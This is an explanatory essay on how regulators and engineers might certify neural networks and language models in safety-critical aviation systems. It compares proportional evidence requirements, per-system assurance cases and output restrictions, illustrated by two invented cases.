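Networks also have a clear advantage over pilots, because engineers can freeze a network and run it through the same landing approach a million times, with a little more glare each time. Human opacity is a good argument against disqualifying a network for opacity alone, but it doesn't justify approving one on as little direct evidence as a pilot needs.

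### Asking for more of everything

Most regulators prefer proportionality. They reason that people need to be more certain when a failure would be worse, and that tests, robustness analysis and explanations each remove a different kind of doubt, so a regulator should ask for more of each as severity rises. EASA's tables broadly follow this pattern, and in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* EASA says it wants low-risk uses to advance faster while the most critical ones get stronger safeguards.

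Two invented cases show where demanding more explanation as the danger rises works badly. In the first, a small network in a flight-control computer receives the aircraft's speed, weight and flap setting, and calculates how far the nose may rise. A limit that is too high could stall the wings and crash the aircraft, so the failure is catastrophic. Engineers prove that the network's limit stays at least two degrees below the stalling angle for every permitted combination of inputs. A separate program checks the proof, which also covers rounding on the installed computer.

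Explaining how the network calculates the limit would add almost nothing to that claim. The engineers still have to show that they have the right stalling angles and haven't overlooked another danger, such as a limit so low that the aircraft can't climb over a hill. They can investigate this by studying the aircraft and plotting the network's outputs. Regulators should demand more of that work as the danger grows, but it is mostly about the requirements, not the inside of the network. EASA would not currently accept this network at level A, however good the proof.

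In the second case, a network recommends an airport when a flight has to divert. A bad recommendation would be a major failure, two classes less severe than a catastrophe. No monitor can check the advice fully, because it depends on things the network never receives, such as a radio message about a blocked runway. Suppose the network gives bad advice once in 1,000 diversions. Pilots who know what it takes into account catch 19 of every 20 bad recommendations, while pilots who don't know catch only half:

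10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

10⁻³ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The right information makes the system ten times safer, so operational explainability is essential in the less dangerous case. The pilot may have no use for it in the more dangerous one.

Supporters of proportionality can reply that severity should determine how strong the whole safety case must be, and that the engineers should then choose the mix of evidence. This version handles both cases and still gives engineers a reason to look inside the model more carefully as the danger grows. An explanation sometimes reveals a missing requirement, as the asthma rule did, and overlooking one does more harm when lives depend on the model. A regulator could therefore expect engineers to try harder to understand a more dangerous model, but need not refuse approval whenever they fail.

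### A separate argument for each system

If the right mix of evidence varies so much, a fixed table may be the wrong tool. Adler and Klaes (2022) argue this in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, drawing on ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. Existing industrial standards list the measures developers should take at each SIL, but Adler and Klaes see two obstacles to writing a similar list for machine learning.

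The first obstacle is that the standards don't put a figure on how effective their software measures have to be, so nobody can show that a new measure for neural networks is as good as an old one for ordinary code. The second is that the targets are strict. At SIL 4, a safety function that acts on demand may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. When Adler and Klaes were writing, learned models generally misclassified between one input in ten and one in 1,000 on common tasks, even after developers had applied many of the usual measures. The best models would have needed at least a tenfold improvement.

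Adler and Klaes propose a separate argument for each system, built on a shared outline. Developers first show that conventional software could hardly do the job. They then reduce the consequences of the model's errors as far as is reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks. Finally, they argue that the model itself is safe enough, which means arguing both that they have reduced its dangerous failures as far as is reasonably practicable and that the remaining failure rate meets a stated target.

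One advantage of a safety argument over a standard table is that the argument has to state its assumptions. If an infrared camera detects workers near a machine, the safety case assumes that their body heat is visible through their clothes, so the factory may have to restrict what people wear. An assessor can spot that assumption without knowing how the detector works internally, whereas a standard table might never mention clothing.

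Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives another reason to argue case by case. Black-box tests alone will typically not be enough, so developers have to combine them with evidence about the model's weaknesses and how well other parts of the system contain its errors. They repeat this work until the safety argument is convincing. For many applications, Burton expects the argument to become convincing only if developers also restrict where or how people use the system.

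The main worry is that two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same argument. Experts at an ExamAI workshop raised this problem, and Adler and Klaes don't claim to have solved it. Rules for conducting an assessment don't specify when to accept its result. Researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, but a review that Adler and Klaes cited found "no plausible justification" for relying on such calculations to approve critical systems. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well. A checklist can also be faster and cheaper than an argument.

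A checklist gives more consistent answers, but they may all be wrong if the checklist omits the danger that matters. A written argument at least lets two assessors find the step where they disagree. Adler and Klaes suggest that everyone could use the same top-level claims as criteria, which would make verdicts easier to compare. Regulators could also set a minimum requirement for every safety case, whatever its argument, such as test data that the developers have never seen. They could have several assessors judge the same sample case to measure how often they agree.

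ISO and IEC have ended up close to this compromise. In 2022 Adler and Klaes expected the future TR 5469 to rely more on rules. The published report does sort models into classes, but engineers who want to use a deep network in a safety function still have to work out much of the safety case for themselves.

### Language models as components

All four positions were developed for models with a narrow task. A large language model, which produces text in response to text, can do many tasks and accepts almost any input. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies several ways such models undermine an ordinary safety case. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and its behaviour varies with the wording of the request. There may be no agreed right answer to test against. An outside supplier may change the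 model without telling the company that uses it.

Suppose an airline uses a language model to search mechanics' notes for faults that need urgent attention. ECA and IFALPA would reject it as a black box. They also warn that AI systems may offer invented solutions, or "hallucinations", without making this clear to the user. Rudin's rule might allow the model, because a short, readable list of keywords would probably miss faults that mechanics describe in unusual ways. The airline would still have to try the keyword list and report the result.

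In principle, engineers can establish a record of reliability by reading the same notes and counting the faults that the model misses. To show that it misses fewer than one urgent fault in 1,000, they need it to catch about 3,000 in a row. If they can collect 100 urgent faults a day, this takes a month. If the supplier also updates the model every month, it will replace each version just as the engineers finish testing it. The airline therefore needs a contract that lets it keep one version until it has tested the next.

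Proportionality is harder to apply when a single sentence can change what a model is used for, because the severity of a failure depends on that use. If someone asks a model that sorts aircraft maintenance notes by urgency to recommend a repair as well, the hazard assessment no longer covers what the model is doing. A safety case can deal with this by limiting the model's use. The model could choose only between "urgent", "routine" and "unclear", with a conventional program rejecting any other output and an engineer reading every note before the aircraft flies again. The model would then affect only the order in which the engineer reads the notes.

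Lee and colleagues offer templates for systems that nobody can restrict so tightly. In one, developers argue that the new system adds no more risk than the people or software it replaces. This comparison doesn't require a perfect answer key, but often nobody has formally certified the old system either. Matching it shows only that the risk has not grown, so a regulator would still have to decide whether the old level was acceptable. For a failure that the old system has never had, the comparison has the same shortage of evidence as any other test.
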